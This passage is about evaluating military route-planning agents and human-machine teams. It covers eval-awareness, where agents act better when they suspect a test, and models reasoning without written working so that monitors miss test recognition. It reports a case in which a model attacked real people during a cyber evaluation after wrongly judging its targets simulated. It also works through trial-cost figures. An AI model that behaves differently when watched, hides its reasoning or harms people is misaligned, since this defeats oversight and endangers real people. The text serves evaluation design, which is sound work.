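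A model can also do worse in an evaluation than in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in ordinary use. The agents worked on long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Giving it the correct purpose and giving it a false one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. A model may fail a test of caution, for example, because it mistakes the test for one of persistence.

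Versions C and D are route planners trained on simulated or recorded flights, so they probably have nothing like a suspicion that they are being tested. Quirks of a simulator can still affect their behaviour. If simulated radars always come on at full strength, C may learn to wait for a strong signal before turning, and then turn too late when a real radar starts weakly. C would then behave differently in tests and in real flights, as a machine that recognises a test might. The newer findings apply directly to language models, such as those behind the AI medics in the triage research or an agent that lets the operator discuss routes with the planner.

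Consider such an agent in the ground station. Suppose it ignores an airspace restriction on 10 per cent of missions that it takes to be real and on 2 per cent of missions that it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96 per cent of the trial missions, the trial will show a rate of about 2.3 per cent:

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10% = 2.32%

The rate in service could be four times as high. Looking only at the missions without suspicion would not help much, because a trial of 200 missions would contain about eight of them, and the agent would have a 43 per cent chance of respecting the restriction on all eight.

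The evaluator also has to know when the agent suspects a test, and the agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to this. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on this work, says that some of these changes have come faster than AISI's researchers anticipated.

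A better approach is to vary the briefing at random. In some simulated missions, the agent would get only its normal instructions. In others, it would also be told that the mission was a test of fuel use, or of obedience to airspace restrictions. If it broke restrictions equally often under all the briefings, that would be some evidence that the briefing doesn't affect its behaviour. Large differences would mean that the trial's average depended on how the agent had interpreted the exercise. Engineers should then compare its decisions with recordings of similar moments on real missions, starting with low-risk missions.

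Bad behaviour in a simulator deserves more weight as evidence than good behaviour. An agent that respects every restriction may do so because it suspects a test. One that breaks a restriction has shown that it can, and that the mission was only simulated is a weak excuse. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it had answered that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. A military agent that mistook a real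 mission for an exercise could do much more damage than one that made the opposite mistake.

### What the extra methods cost

Simulator time and trained operators are scarce, so evaluators need to know which methods are worth adding. The table shows how many operator missions each method adds to a basic trial in which 20 operators each fly one scored mission with one planner.

| Method | What it tests | Extra operator missions |
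|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | Whether the operator improves on the machine | 0 |
| Operators alone | Whether the machine improves on the operator | 20 |
| Unfamiliar partners | How the pair performs before practice | 0, if evaluators keep the practice scores |
| Three more sessions | Whether adjustment settles, and how quickly | 60 |
| Four more planners | Whether the result holds for the training method | 80 if every operator meets every planner, 0 if operators divide into groups |
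| Retest after an update | Whether the new planner suits the same operators | 12 per update, if six operators fly with the old and new versions |

For version C, the sensible choice is to add the two baselines, the practice scores and the extra sessions, which brings the total to 100 missions, including the original 20. The squadron does not need more planners, because it will use only the one it has tested. For version D, adding four planners would bring the total to 180 missions if every operator worked with all of them.

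Some human factors specialists will object that the field already has enough methods and only needs to use them more often. Paul and colleagues' pilot study, which used existing questionnaires after each of six flights, is a good example. These specialists are right about the instruments, because a workload rating can still measure workload after the planner has changed, and an operator's forecasts are as easy to score after an update as before it. Repeated use also deals with two of the four assumptions, since it can reveal changes in the partner and show whether the operator has adjusted.

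But repetition doesn't solve the other two problems. Flying 1,000 missions with one planner still samples only one planner, so the standard error for the training method stays at 5 or more. If the machine recognises a test, repeating that test gives a more precise estimate only of how the machine behaves when it recognises one. Evaluators can keep the same post-test questionnaires, but to address these problems they have to change which partners they test and what those partners can infer about the test.

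Retesting will be the largest expense. With weekly updates, twelve missions per update adds up to 624 a year, more than three times as many as in the first trial. Each retest also provides only weak evidence. If the change in score varies between operators with a standard deviation of 10, a test with six operators has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if it is about 14 points or more. Most harmful updates would lower the score by less than that. Evaluators could combine results over several updates to find out whether updates tend to help, but this would not identify which ones were harmful.

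The first step of the staged re-acceptance, the overnight comparison of old and new planners, needs no operators. If engineers called in operators only when enough routes had changed, and that happened after one update in four, the squadron would need 156 operator missions a year instead of 624. Updating less often would reduce the number further.
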